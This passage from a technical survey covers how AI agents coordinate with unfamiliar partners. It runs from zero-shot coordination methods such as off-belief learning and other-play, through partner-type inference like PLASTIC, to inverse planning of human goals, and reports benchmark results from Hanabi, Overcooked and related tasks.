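Self-play agents learn to use the light because doing so loses no points. About half the runs settle on "on means cat" and the rest on "on means dog", so pairs from different runs score 10 if their conventions match and −10 if they don't. A Bob trained with level-1 off-belief learning treats the light as random, so he expects 0 from guessing and prefers to quit for 0.5. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from quitting and 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes it. Pairs of off-belief agents from separate runs also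 did this and scored 5. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) also treats removing the barrier as the best strategy for players with no prior agreement.

Alice assumes that only past actions were random, and this restriction matters. An older approach trains her as a best response to a Bob who acts randomly, so he might guess wrong or quit even when he can see the pet. Removing the barrier would then be worth about −4.8 points, so she quits for 1 point instead.

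The theory held less well at higher levels. Runs began to diverge because the agents encounter some situations too rarely to learn much about them, and because each level amplifies the errors of the level below.

In Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* also paired its agents with a bot that imitates human games from an online platform.

| Training method | With its own partner | Cross-play | With the bot that imitates people |
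|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play row comes from the older experiment with mixed network designs, so its cross-play score is not strictly comparable. The level-1 agents, which took each other's hints literally, scored almost 21 out of 25, so conventions account for only the last few points in this game, at least between two well-trained agents.

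### Randomness and shared attention

Off-belief learning is laborious because it needs a simulator, a second network that guesses hidden cards and a separate round of training for every level. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that changing one setting in a standard algorithm can achieve much of the same effect. Developers commonly give a learning agent a small bonus for entropy, which means spreading its choices over several actions, so that it keeps exploring. Forkel and colleagues made this bonus much larger.

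They illustrate this with a game in which each player picks one of three actions:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Play 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Play 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two agents trained together in self-play settle on action 1 or action 2 and earn 2 points, but agents from different pairs can lose 2 points if one picks action 1 and the other picks action 2. Action 3 always earns 1 point. A large bonus for random behavior during training keeps both agents close to random, so actions 1 and 2 each earn about a third of a point on average, while action 3 still earns 1. Every training run therefore learns to prefer action 3. After training, the developer removes the remaining randomness by having the agent always take its most probable action.

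Forkel and colleagues prove that, for every cooperative game of the kind studied here, an idealised form of training always reaches the same policy once the bonus exceeds some finite value. They also prove that this policy treats symmetric options alike, without anyone having to list the symmetries. In Hanabi, a standard algorithm with a bonus weight of 0.05 achieved higher cross-play scores than any of the earlier specialised methods.

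All runs may agree on a policy that isn't good. In the lever game, agents trained with a large bonus would favour the nine 1-point levers, as untrained agents do, and match one time in nine. Forkel and colleagues give other counterexamples, including the card game Yokai, where a bonus large enough to make all runs agree produces extremely poor play.

Some games have no safe option like the 0.9 lever. Benintendi and colleagues had two agents try to choose the same card out of five, with colours and positions shuffled separately for each agent so that no card stood out. Agents trained with other-play did no better than chance. Their method, MATE, adds a signal that agents can interpret immediately. Each agent receives a map of where its partner's network is directing visual attention, and learns to attend to the objects that the partner is about to attend to. After seven steps, the agents choose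 a card. They matched 87% of the time with the partners they trained with and 82% with partners from other training runs. When Benintendi and colleagues removed the shared map, the relabelling or the training on objects, cross-play fell to chance.

The comparison slightly favors MATE, because the other-play agents received no information about their partner and could not have beaten chance. MATE's lead was smaller in the cooking task, where partners can watch each other work. It scored 132 in cross-play, compared with 117 for other-play and 125 for the high-entropy method. Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with AI partners. A person has no attention map to transmit, but an eye-tracking camera might provide a rough substitute.

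### Overcooked V2

The cooking task comes from *OvercookedV2*, a benchmark that Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) built because they doubted the original Overcooked. In the original, two cooks on a grid fetch onions, fill pots and deliver soup, and both see the whole kitchen. Agents trained by self-play often fail at this game when paired with strangers. Gessler and colleagues suspected that many of these failures had little to do with conventions, and that agents were freezing in situations they had never encountered, such as a plate on an unusual counter.

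To test this, they recorded moments from games between agents from different training runs and started training episodes from those moments. Each agent still trained only with its own partners, so agents from different runs could not develop a common code. In one kitchen, the average cross-play score rose from 138 to 193, against a self-play score of 200. In the largest kitchen, it rose from 59 to 140, still 44 points below the self-play score. Unfamiliar situations therefore explain most of the gap between cross-play and self-play, but perhaps not all of it.

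Overcooked V2 gives the cooks something to communicate. Each sees only the area nearby, there are several recipes, and in the new kitchens only one cook can see which recipe the customer wants. The kitchens come in three kinds:

- In grounded coordination, the informed cook can pay to press a button that displays the recipe. This is Cat and Dog spread over a longer game.
- In test-time protocol formation there is no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct.
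- In demo cook there is neither, and the other cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients that the informed one carries and puts in the pot.

Gessler and colleagues used each of four methods to train ten agents or pairs. Fictitious co-play trains one agent to work with a collection of self-play agents, including partly trained ones. The table gives the average self-play score, then the cross-play score. The self-play score for the wide demo kitchen is the one Chirra and colleagues report.

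| Kitchen | Self-play | Self-play with extra starting situations | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
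| Demo, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

Scores fall below zero because wrong deliveries lose points. Self-play agents had learned, for instance, to put an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal, and with a stranger they stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. The extra starting situations no longer prevent these failures, except partly in the simple demo kitchen. Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to do well in the grounded kitchens but did not include it in their comparison. Programs written by language-model coding agents have since outscored all four methods in every kitchen.

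The test-time kitchens are the hardest for any method that works by removing conventions. Suppose there are two soups, onion and tomato, and only one cook knows which was ordered. That cook can signal only by leaving a plate on the left or the right counter. Neither counter is linked to either soup, so the partner's first delivery is a guess. If the plate was on the left and onion turned out to be correct, the two can treat left as onion for the rest of the game and fill every later order correctly.

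A fixed policy responds to a plate on the left the same way at the tenth order as at the first. If it always responds by making onion, it suits half of all possible partners, and if it ignores the plates, it is right half the time with every partner. To do better, an agent has to remember earlier orders and use them to work out what the signal means. A level-1 off-belief agent can't do this because it treats each new plate as a random act, even after nine successes. A level-2 agent can't either, because it assumes that a level-1 partner placed the plates, and that partner had no reason to place them by recipe. *Off-Belief Learning* acknowledges this gap, since people often introduce conventions in the middle of a game.

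In principle, other-play allows partners to establish a signal's meaning during an episode. Each relabelling lasts the whole episode, so a signal that worked once can keep its meaning, just as a matched lever can in the two-round game. But ties between equally good strategies also return. A pair can keep the code after a success or reverse it every time, and both rules work equally well if both partners follow the same one. The objective doesn't select the rule that people would find natural.

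### Partners with habits of their own

In Hanabi, other-play's agents scored 21.77 with one another but 8.55 with the bot that imitates people. This is partly because training consistently leads separate runs to the same convention, using number hints to mean "play this card". With a bot that prefers colour hints, they averaged only 4.05. High cross-play scores between runs of one method therefore don't show that the agents have avoided conventions, since every run may have learned the same one.

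Tests with people gave similar results. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board-game club play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and other-play did better on 15 of the 20 decks. The improvement is clear, but the trial was small. The scores also include points that a pair had collected before losing its last life, which happened in 45% of the other-play games. Under the published rules, all of those games would score zero.

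Off-belief learning comes closer to human play, and its higher levels do slightly better with the imitation bot than its lower ones. This did not hold in three-player games, where level 4 reached 23.02 in cross-play but level 2 had the best score with the imitation bot, 14.09. The bot scored 17.46 with copies of itself. Fukushima and Puphal found that no level came close to people in using hints that point to one card but mean another, which may partly explain the low scores with the bot.

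The approach also discards information that people rely on. In a problem made famous by the economist Thomas Schelling, two friends lose each other in New York and have to choose a meeting place without talking. They can do it because some places are better known than others. The zero-shot setting rules out such clues because it assumes that players share no labels. Two people at the ten levers might both pull the first one, or the red one. An agent that reasons its way to the 0.9 lever would then fail to match a human partner. Similarly, a formal model of a kitchen may treat the left and right of the sink as interchangeable even though a right-handed cook does not.

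*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) makes this objection and instead trains an agent to know many conventions and find out which of them a partner can follow. The method first trains a varied set of self-play agents and groups them by who works well with whom, treating each group as a convention. It then trains followers, each able to adapt to some of the conventions but not all. The final agent trains with both the self-play agents and the followers. It learns to try a higher-reward convention for a few moves, keep it if the partner follows, and otherwise adapt to the partner.

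When conventions differed in value, this agent scored 10–50% higher than earlier methods with partners who could adapt, and up to 5% lower with partners who couldn't. In a 20-round matching game, it held out for three to six moves before adapting to a partner with one fixed habit, while most other agents adapted within three. When all conventions were worth the same, it had no consistent advantage. Every partner was a program, and the agent can offer only conventions it found in training. In a kitchen, it would try putting the knives on the other side of the sink a few times to see whether the cook minds. A cook who keeps reaching for a missing knife may be more bothered than the few points lost in the experiments suggest.

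## Working out how a partner behaves

An agent can also try to learn a stranger's habits. The usual method assumes that partners come in a limited number of types, each a hypothesis about a partner's whole way of acting, written as a policy. The agent keeps a library of types and a belief about which one it is facing. It updates the belief after every action it sees, then plays a best response to it.

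### A belief over types

Suppose the robot knows what the stranger is cooking but not how they clean up. Its library holds two types of cook. A tidy cook washes a utensil straight after using it with probability 0.8, and a messy cook does so with probability 0.3. The robot starts by assigning each type a probability of 0.5 and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, as it would update a belief about the goal.

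After the stranger washes one spoon, the weight for "tidy" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the weight for the alternative is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the belief in "tidy" is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or about 0.73. After a second wash, the likelihoods multiply to 0.64 and 0.09, and the belief rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.09), or about 0.88.

Suppose the robot can either chop or wash up. Chopping is worth 8 points with a tidy cook and 2 with a messy one, who runs out of clean bowls. Washing up is worth 3 points with a tidy cook, because they collide at the sink, and 9 with a messy one. At the start, chopping is worth 5 points on average and washing up is worth 6. After the robot sees the cook wash up twice, chopping is worth about 7.3 and washing up about 3.7, so the robot should chop.

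A newcomer can't always tell partner types apart by watching. *An Analysis Framework for Ad Hoc Teamwork Tasks* (Barrett and Stone, 2012) describes a game where two players each choose A or B and score only if they match. The partner either always plays A or copies the newcomer's previous move. As long as the newcomer plays A, both types play A too, so it learns nothing about its partner's type. Suppose matching on A scores 0.5 and matching on B scores 1. The newcomer can test its partner by playing B twice. Neither type matches the first B, but a copier matches the second and every later one. If the partner doesn't match the second B, the newcomer goes back to A, having scored one point less than if it had played A throughout. If the two types are equally likely, the test is worth making when more than four rounds remain.

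### When the partner is not in the library

Now suppose the stranger washes utensils 60 times in 100, which neither type predicts. The evidence then favours "tidy" by about 6,000 to one. If they had washed them 50 times instead, it would favour "messy" by about 800,000 to one. In both cases the robot ends up nearly certain of the type, but its estimate of how often the stranger washes up is 20 percentage points off. Bayes' rule only compares the types with one another, so more evidence doesn't reveal that all of them are wrong.

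A type can also be too rigid. If it gives some action probability zero and the partner takes that action once, the type's weight drops to zero and stays there, even if it predicted all the partner's other actions correctly.

Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly*, replaced Bayes' rule with a gentler update for this reason:

loss = 1 − P(action | type)

new b(type) ∝ b(type) × (1 − η × loss)

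Here P(action | type) is the probability of the action under a given type, b(type) is the belief in that type, and the constant η is at most 0.5. With η = 0.1, a type under which the partner's last action had zero probability loses a tenth of its weight instead of all of it. But beliefs also change more slowly, and two washed spoons would raise the belief in "tidy" only from 0.50 to 0.53. The argument for this update is partly theoretical, and Barrett and colleagues mention only informal tests in which it beat plain Bayes.

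They also state that the gentler update is guaranteed to find the true type if the library contains it. This is right for partners who always do the same thing in the same situation, but the update can fail for partners who act partly at random, because it favours confident predictions too much. For example, a cook might wash up 60% of the time, and the library might contain that exact type and one that always washes up. Over ten typical actions with η = 0.1, the true type keeps 0.96⁶ × 0.94⁴, or 0.61, of its weight, while the false type keeps 0.9⁴, or 0.66, so the update favours the false type.

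### PLASTIC

The update is part of an algorithm called PLASTIC, which has two versions. One learns a model of each past teammate and uses those models to plan. It simulates many games, each with a teammate type drawn from its current belief, and records how well its own moves turned out. The other version doesn't plan, but learns a policy for working with each past team and follows the one for the most probable team.

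Barrett and colleagues tested the planning version of PLASTIC in the pursuit game, where four predators on a grid have to surround a prey. They compared it with an agent that copies its teammates, and scored each by the number of captures in 500 steps. On a 20 × 20 grid, when PLASTIC already knew how its teammates behaved, it made 15.07 captures with one hand-written type of teammate and 14.47 with another. The copying agent made 6.12 and 2.60, because the teammates it copied were poor hunters.

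A harder test used predators that students had written for a class. PLASTIC had only four hand-written types in its library, and none matched the students' predators, but it still averaged 13.36 captures, against 9.97 for copying the student's agent. This surprised Barrett and colleagues, who expected planning with a wrong model to do worse than copying. The four types were evidently close enough in this game, but they note that the error of a plan built on imperfect teammate models has no upper bound.

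Learned models also helped the agent work with a new team. The agent watched 28 student teams for 50,000 steps each, fitted a decision tree to each team, and then joined a 29th. It did somewhat worse than when the library included a model of that team, but clearly better than the copier. It improved further when it combined the old data with 100 steps of watching the new team, and ten steps produced a model about as useful.

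For simulated robot soccer, where planning is too slow, the agent used the version with ready-made policies. Its teammates came from seven teams in the 2013 RoboCup competition, and it had practised for 100,000 episodes with each. Within five episodes, the agent rated the correct team most probable 90% of the time, and it soon scored about as often as if it had been told which team it was on. A rival that chose among the same seven policies using only goals needed thousands of episodes to improve noticeably, because goals are rare and noisy, while every movement of a teammate is evidence. The agent had trained with all seven teams, although the paper's abstract calls them "previously unknown". The soccer result therefore shows that the agent can quickly recognise teams it has trained with, and only the pursuit result bears on strangers.

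### Poor visibility and changing teams

PLASTIC must see the whole scene and, in the pursuit task, each teammate's actions. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) removes both requirements. It trains a recurrent network, which updates a memory at every step, to identify the team and the task from the agent's own actions and its limited view of the surroundings. The agent then blends its stored policies, weighted by the network's probabilities. This works in grids with up to about a million states, but the method is restricted to teams the agent already knows.

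People may also join or leave partway through a task. If a second cook walks in, a network built for one partner cannot take the newcomer as input. Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2023) address this in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-Based Policy Learning*. A recurrent network condenses each teammate's recent behaviour into a short list of numbers, a learned type. A graph network, which treats every agent as a node connected to the others, uses these lists to predict what each teammate will do next. The estimated value of a joint action is a sum of terms for single agents and for pairs, so terms can be added or removed as teammates come and go. The agent uses its predictions of their actions to work out the average value of each of its own, and takes the action with the highest.

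### Partner models that nobody asked for

All these methods build in a partner model. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) asked whether one would emerge without being built in. They trained a plain recurrent network to deliver soup in Overcooked, with no extra objective for predicting the partner.

The partners could do two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving, and differed in how long they paused between actions on each. The agent could not see these speeds, but it could decide at every step which job its partner worked on. To choose well, it needed some idea of what the partner was good at. The partners' speeds in testing were mostly different from those in training.

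Agents trained this way outscored both a network without memory and a recurrent network trained with a single partner, and they tended to assign each partner the job that partner did faster. To check whether the network's memory contained the partner's speeds, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the speed from the memory, on episodes with 46 partners in five kitchens. The probes did no better than chance at the start of an episode but improved as the agent saw more of its partner.

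The condition in the title comes from another comparison, with agents that trained with the same varied partners but could not assign jobs. The probes recovered much less from these agents' memories, less even than from agents that had trained with only one partner. Training with many kinds of partners was not enough to make an agent represent them; the agent also had to make a decision that depended on how they differed.

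In another test, the partner changed halfway through an episode from fast at preparing to fast at serving. Soup production dropped and then recovered as the agent moved the new partner to serving. The agent had practised handling such switches in training. "Blind" agents, which could perceive only their own square and what they were holding, delivered 9.43 soups per episode with new partners of varying competence, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without memory.

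A successful probe shows that the memory contains the partner's speed, but not that the agent's decisions depend on it. The match between jobs and speeds makes such dependence likely, though an experiment that altered the memory directly would give better evidence. The agent also had unusual power over its partners, who switched jobs the moment it chose, which a stranger may not do.

### Separating the partner from the task

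An agent that learns a partner's habits while they make soup together should be able to apply what it learned when they make salad. To allow this, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, split the agent's policy into modules. All partners share a task module, which holds what anyone needs to do the task, such as how to make soup. Each partner also gets a small module for the conventions the pair has settled on, such as whether the knives go left or right of the sink. During training, a penalty keeps the task module's choices close to the average over all partners, which pushes habits peculiar to one partner into that partner's module. The agent can then reuse the task module with a new partner and learn only a new partner module, or reuse the partner module when a familiar partner takes on a new task. It still has to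 spend some time with each new person to learn their module.

Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, chose something else to carry between tasks, namely what the partner is able to do. If someone leaves a heavy pot for the robot, they may prefer it that way or they may be unable to lift it, and only the inability will hold for every heavy object in the house. Their method writes capabilities as a list of yes-or-no entries, such as whether the person can chop, and updates it after each shared task:

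1. Draw 500 possible lists at random.
2. For each list, plan how the two partners would do the task if that list were true.
3. Keep the lists whose plan comes close to what actually happened.
4. Count a capability as present if more than half of all the lists kept so far include it.

The robot then uses the resulting list to plan the next task. In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. The share of the robot's actions that the partner had to correct fell from about 75% to under 30% with a fairly able partner, and to under 5% with a severely limited one.

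In a version of Overcooked with ten capabilities, the estimates again improved, to about two errors in ten, and the robot gave its partner far fewer impossible jobs. But corrections hardly fell for two of the three kinds of partner, and fell only modestly for the third. There are many good ways to make a salad, so the robot can know that its partner is able to chop without knowing whether they are about to.

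The method also worked poorly with people. Fifteen participants played 225 episodes of this game with an assistant that followed a fixed policy, and the game barred each participant from certain actions. The method compares behaviour with a single ideal plan per list, and it ruled out nearly every list because people rarely followed the ideal plan. A revised version compares behaviour with up to 50 plans per list. For the three kinds of restriction, it cut the error rate from 0.49 to 0.29, from 0.75 to 0.39 and from 0.46 to 0.27.

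These are large improvements on a poor starting point. For two of the restrictions, the person lacked three of the ten capabilities, so a robot that assumed the person could do everything would have had an error rate of 0.30, compared with 0.29 and 0.27 for the revised method. Tisnikar and colleagues worked from recordings, so the study doesn't show whether the estimates would have helped anyone.

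### Adapting from the record alone

Language models can often learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. In-context reinforcement learning aims to give agents the same ability. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads the record of an interaction and is meant to choose better actions as the record grows. The record shows how a partner behaves, so the approach looks well suited to working with strangers. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Overcooked V2.

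Jing and colleagues trained ordinary learning agents beside 80 simulated partners and recorded about 150 million steps of play. Three systems then learned from this data. The first, a transformer trained by algorithm distillation, learned to predict the next action of an agent that was still improving, in the hope that it would reproduce the improvement. The second, the decision-pretrained transformer, learned to predict what a fully trained agent would do, given a sample of past play. The third, adapted from AMAGO, learned to maximise reward. The researchers tested the systems with hand-written partners, which chose different actions from the training partners in most situations. Each test ran for 100 episodes with the same partner.

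| Average score | Algorithm distillation | Decision-pretrained | AMAGO | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The scores hardly changed between the first 20 episodes and the last 20, so the agents were not learning about their partners. Most of the points seem to have come from the partners. The most self-sufficient family of partners scored about 40 in most familiar kitchens whether its teammate was a transformer or acted at random, and the family that needed the most help usually scored zero. In one kitchen, the transformers made things worse for that second family, scoring −18.0 and −23.4, while random actions scored 0.

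Jing and colleagues tried the obvious fixes. Telling the algorithm-distillation agent what its partner had just done raised its average from 8.1 to 9.0 in familiar kitchens but lowered it from 2.6 to −0.5 in new ones. Using larger models, records of up to 10,000 steps, or a recurrent network instead of the transformer helped only slightly or inconsistently. The agents worked somewhat better with unseen partners of the same sort as the training partners, but they still did not improve much during play.

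This result seems to conflict with that of Mon-Williams and colleagues, whose small recurrent network adapted within an episode, but the experiments differ in several ways. That network learned by acting, while these systems learned from recordings. Its partners varied in speed but not in strategy, and it could influence them directly. No study has changed these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. The benchmark shows that exposing a capable sequence model to a partner's behaviour isn't enough to produce a partner model, at least with these training methods and in this one game.

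### Partners who adapt too

Every partner so far followed a fixed policy. The soccer players reacted to where the newcomer ran, but their way of reacting stayed the same. People adapt, so an agent can correctly predict what a partner has been doing and still fail to coordinate. Suppose the robot gets ready to make tomato salad and the stranger gets ready to make lettuce salad. Each notices what the other is doing and switches to match, so they are still preparing different salads. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in repeated coordination games.

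The way out that Loftin and Oliehoek suggest, and that NestRL follows, is to put the adapting in order. Biswas and colleagues use a kitchen where two players can make any of three salads, and each salad needs one ingredient from each player's side. The players cannot talk. Training has three levels:

- Level 0 partners are fixed. Each always makes the same salad.
- Level 1 partners learn to work with several level 0 partners, and then stop learning.
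- The level 2 agent learns to work with the level 1 partners.

The partners at each level are frozen while the next level trains, so the two sides cannot develop a private code together. Biswas and colleagues prove this under assumptions that include level 0 partners using no such code and the policy being ideal with every partner in the set.

Level 1 partners learned to wait, committing to a salad after their fixed partner in 85.5% of episodes. The level 2 agent, which had trained with partners who wait, learned to go first in 79.6% of episodes. Agents trained in the usual way, only with fixed partners, had also learned to wait. When they met an adaptive partner, they went first in 23% to 46% of episodes, and often both waited.

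Five earlier methods trained with fixed partners succeeded about 95% of the time with such partners, but only 35% to 56% with new adaptive ones. NestRL reached 82% with these new partners. Its network was not the main reason, since the same network reached 63% with ordinary training, and the networks from the five earlier methods reached 68% to 92% when trained in levels. The test was fairly easy because the new adaptive partners came from the same procedure as the ones in training, with different random seeds.

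When partners could make only some of the salads, the level 2 agent learned to probe by picking up one ingredient and holding it. A partner who could use it fetched the matching one in about 12 steps instead of 29. The agent succeeded 77% of the time overall, compared with 28% to 41% for the earlier methods. But it recovered poorly from wrong guesses, switching to the partner's kind of salad in 61% of those cases and then succeeding only 21% of the time.

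Twenty-five people also played with NestRL and with PACE, the strongest of the earlier methods. They completed 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. Success rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE, and people rated NestRL as more adaptive. The study is small, but it tested the methods with real people, who could change their minds.

The robot could safely go first in this kitchen because all three salads earned the same reward. If a stranger had promised someone a lettuce salad, they would be worse off with a robot that went ahead with the tomatoes, especially if they tended to follow its lead. Biswas and colleagues leave the problem of partners with hidden goals to future work.

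## Working out what a partner wants

When a partner's goal is hidden, a helper can treat the partner's actions as evidence of it. For each goal the partner might have, the helper estimates how likely someone with that goal would be to act as the partner did. Researchers call this inverse planning because the helper has to plan for each possible goal and then compare the plans with the partner's actions. Cognitive scientists use the same idea to explain how people infer one another's intentions.

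### Inverse planning

The helper needs a model of how someone with goal θ would behave. The usual assumption is that they act roughly well:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward a person with goal θ can expect from taking action a in state s. The person is more likely to take actions with higher Q, but may still take worse ones. β sets how reliably they pick the best action. At β = 0 they act at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best action. The helper uses these probabilities in Bayes' rule to update its belief about the person's goal.

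Suppose the stranger is equally likely to be making soup or a pasta bake, and can step towards the onions or towards the cheese. For someone making soup, the step towards the onions is worth 1 point more. For someone making the bake, the step towards the cheese is worth 1 point more. Each step towards the onions then multiplies the odds of soup by e^β, and the robot's belief in soup grows like this:

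| Steps towards the onions | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 95% |
| Two | 88% | 99.8% |

Suppose the stranger is tired and acts with β = 1, but the robot assumes β = 3. After two steps towards the onions, the robot puts its chance of being wrong at 1 in 400, when it is actually about 1 in 8. If the robot instead assumes too low a β, it wastes time waiting for evidence it doesn't need.

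The robot can guard against overconfidence by considering several values of β. If it considers 1 and 3 equally likely, two steps make it 95% sure that the stranger wants soup, instead of 99.8%. This doesn't help much when the stranger makes the same mistake repeatedly, because the formula treats each mistake as independent of the others. A stranger who wants cheese but believes it is kept beside the onions may take three steps in the wrong direction, and even at β = 1 the robot will then be 95% sure that the stranger wants soup. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites earlier work showing that repeated errors distort this kind of inference. This is a serious weakness because people's errors are often systematic.

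### Why actions alone don't settle the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann's own result goes further. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour, with all the person's biases included. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Many pairs produce the same policy. Here are two explanations of a stranger who makes soup:

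- They want soup, and always take the best action for getting it.
- They want to avoid soup, and always take the worst action for avoiding it.

Both explanations predict the same actions in every kitchen, so the robot can't choose between them by watching for longer. The inverse planning formula has the same ambiguity, because changing the signs of both β and Q leaves their product, and therefore every probability, the same.

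Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a strange enough planner. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how badly a helper could do as a result. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible.

Preferring simple explanations probably won't rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Turning the sensible explanation into its perverse twin takes little more than two minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long. Other absurd explanations, such as that the stranger wanted only to make exactly the movements they made, are probably shorter than the sensible one. A realistic account needs a longer program because it has to specify how forgetful, impatient and easily misled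 the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it, since nobody has a formal definition of a realistic account. Their results also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language.

To break the tie, a helper needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people tend to want or how rational they are, and no observation can supply them. Inverse planning makes at least two. It assumes that β is positive, which rules out the perverse cook, and it usually considers only a short list of goals, which leaves out "make exactly these movements". People often agree about what someone else wants, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some such assumptions.

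The perverse cook is a far-fetched case, but ordinary human weakness raises the same problem. Suppose someone buys vegetables every Monday and orders a takeaway every Tuesday. They may prefer takeaways, or they may want to cook but lack the energy. A robot that assumes a high β, meaning that people reliably choose what they prefer, will help them order the takeaway. Asking them would help, but answering is also an action, so the robot would still have to assume something about how people's answers relate to what they want.

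### Inferring the task and the teammate together

Once a designer makes such assumptions, the robot can hold beliefs about a partner's goals and habits at the same time. Melo and Sardinha (2016) divided ad hoc teamwork into identifying the task, identifying how the teammates behave, and planning a response. In one of their two methods, the newcomer weights each possible task by how well it predicts what the teammate does. In the other, it treats the task as a hidden part of its planning problem.

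A group in Lisbon that includes both of them then removed some of the information the newcomer relies on. Ribeiro, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Helping People on the Fly*, worked on human–robot teams, with a robot that identified the task without observing its teammate's actions, though it still needed to see the whole scene. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2022), in *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks*, let the agent work from a partial view, but assumed that teammates act optimally for whatever task they have. In *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) they dropped that assumption too. The agent now has a library in which each entry m combines a task with a way of doing it, such as "soup, following the recipe" or "soup, chopping everything first". It updates its belief in each entry by how well that entry predicts what it sees next:

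new b(m) ∝ b(m) × P(next observation | own last action, history, m)

The agent has already worked out a policy for every entry, and it mixes these policies in proportion to its beliefs.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on 70 entries from 11 simulated settings. On average, the correct entry became the most probable after 5 steps, and its probability reached about 70% after 10 steps and about 90% after 20. Only one setting, a pursuit game with eight entries, required the agent to infer both the task and the teammate. The other ten varied only the task or only the teammate. In the pursuit game, the agent scored 82.7, compared with 84.4 for an agent that knew the correct entry and 35.3 for one that followed a randomly chosen entry at every step.

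Identifying what the partner wanted mattered much less in some other settings. In Overcooked, the agent scored 25.3 and the random chooser scored 27.9, a difference well within the noise. In another setting, a robot helped a simulated human secure an abandoned power plant without knowing whether the human was exploring rooms or clearing toxic waste. The random chooser did almost as well as the agent there, scoring 93.8 against 94.8.

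The library also has to include the correct entry, and it grows quickly. Ten dishes and ten kinds of cook make 100 entries, and the agent needs a policy for each. On the largest map, with 4,831 states, computing one policy took about 12 hours on average. The line between a task and a convention can also be blurred. In a later test of RecBayes, Ribeiro and colleagues defined tasks by which agent had to pick up an apple from which side, though most people would call that a convention in a kitchen.

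Research on ad hoc teamwork has concentrated on teams made up only of artificial agents, according to *HOTSPOT*, a proposed framework for teams of robots and people. Nearly all the evidence from these libraries likewise comes from simulated teammates.

### Working out who is doing what

Even when two cooks agree on the dish, each has to guess which part the other is doing. In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) apply inverse planning to this problem with a method called Bayesian Delegation. Each agent keeps a belief over allocations, which are complete assignments of agents to jobs. Two cooks and two jobs give four allocations, two in which the cooks split the jobs and two in which they work on the same one.

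The method goes through these steps:

1. Give each allocation a starting probability that is higher if its jobs are quick to finish, and zero if a job can't start yet.
2. After every move, update the beliefs, using exp(βQ) to judge how well each agent's move fits its supposed job.
3. Take the most probable allocation, and plan the next move for one's own part in it.
4. Reset the starting probabilities whenever a job is finished or a new one becomes possible.

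When an agent works out who is doing what, it includes itself and judges its own moves as an outsider would. Two agents who have watched the same game therefore tend towards the same view without communicating.

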